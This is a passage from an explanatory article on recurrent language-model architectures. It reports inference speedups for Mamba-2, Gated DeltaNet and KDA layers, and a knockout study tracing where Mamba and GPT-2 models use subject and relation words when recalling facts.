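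With eight vectors, the recurrent layers ran up to 7.3 times as fast as with the standard method in a Mamba-2 model, 5.0 times in a Gated DeltaNet model and 5.2 times in a KDA model. Complete models gain less, because the weights and the remaining attention layers take as long as before. Nemotron 3 Super, the Mamba-2 hybrid, generated up to 2.77 times as many tokens per second after prompts of 2,000 tokens, and up to 2.33 times as many after prompts of 8,000.

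### Comparisons between architectures

SketchSSM's speedups come from comparing different ways of running the same model. The closest evidence comparing architectures concerns depth. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), Endy, Grosbard and colleagues tested Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models could complete, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked the flow of information from particular words to the last token, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. In a Mamba layer, this means removing an earlier word's contribution to what the last token reads from the state.

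In all three models, blocking the subject ("Beats Music") did the most damage somewhat past the middle of the network. GPT-2 relied on the words that express the relation ("is owned by") most in its first layers, while the Mamba models relied on them only in later layers. Within Mamba, the parts of the state that fade slowly carried nearly all the information about the subject.

These results give positions relative to each network's depth, which cannot be converted into time. Layer numbers can be misleading even when comparing similar designs. In Kim's experiments, information about the next token appeared three to four layers earlier in the Sequential model than in the Two-tower model, but Sequential's prediction layers cannot start until its whole state tower has finished. Within a single Mamba model, the lens readouts peaked earlier in the recurrent state than in the residual stream.

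None of these studies measures how long recurrent models and transformers take to access the same stored fact. A fair test would train both on the same data, check that both had stored the fact, and report the delay separately in tokens, layers and milliseconds. It would also have to count failures, since reading a recurrent state quickly doesn't help if the state no longer holds the fact.
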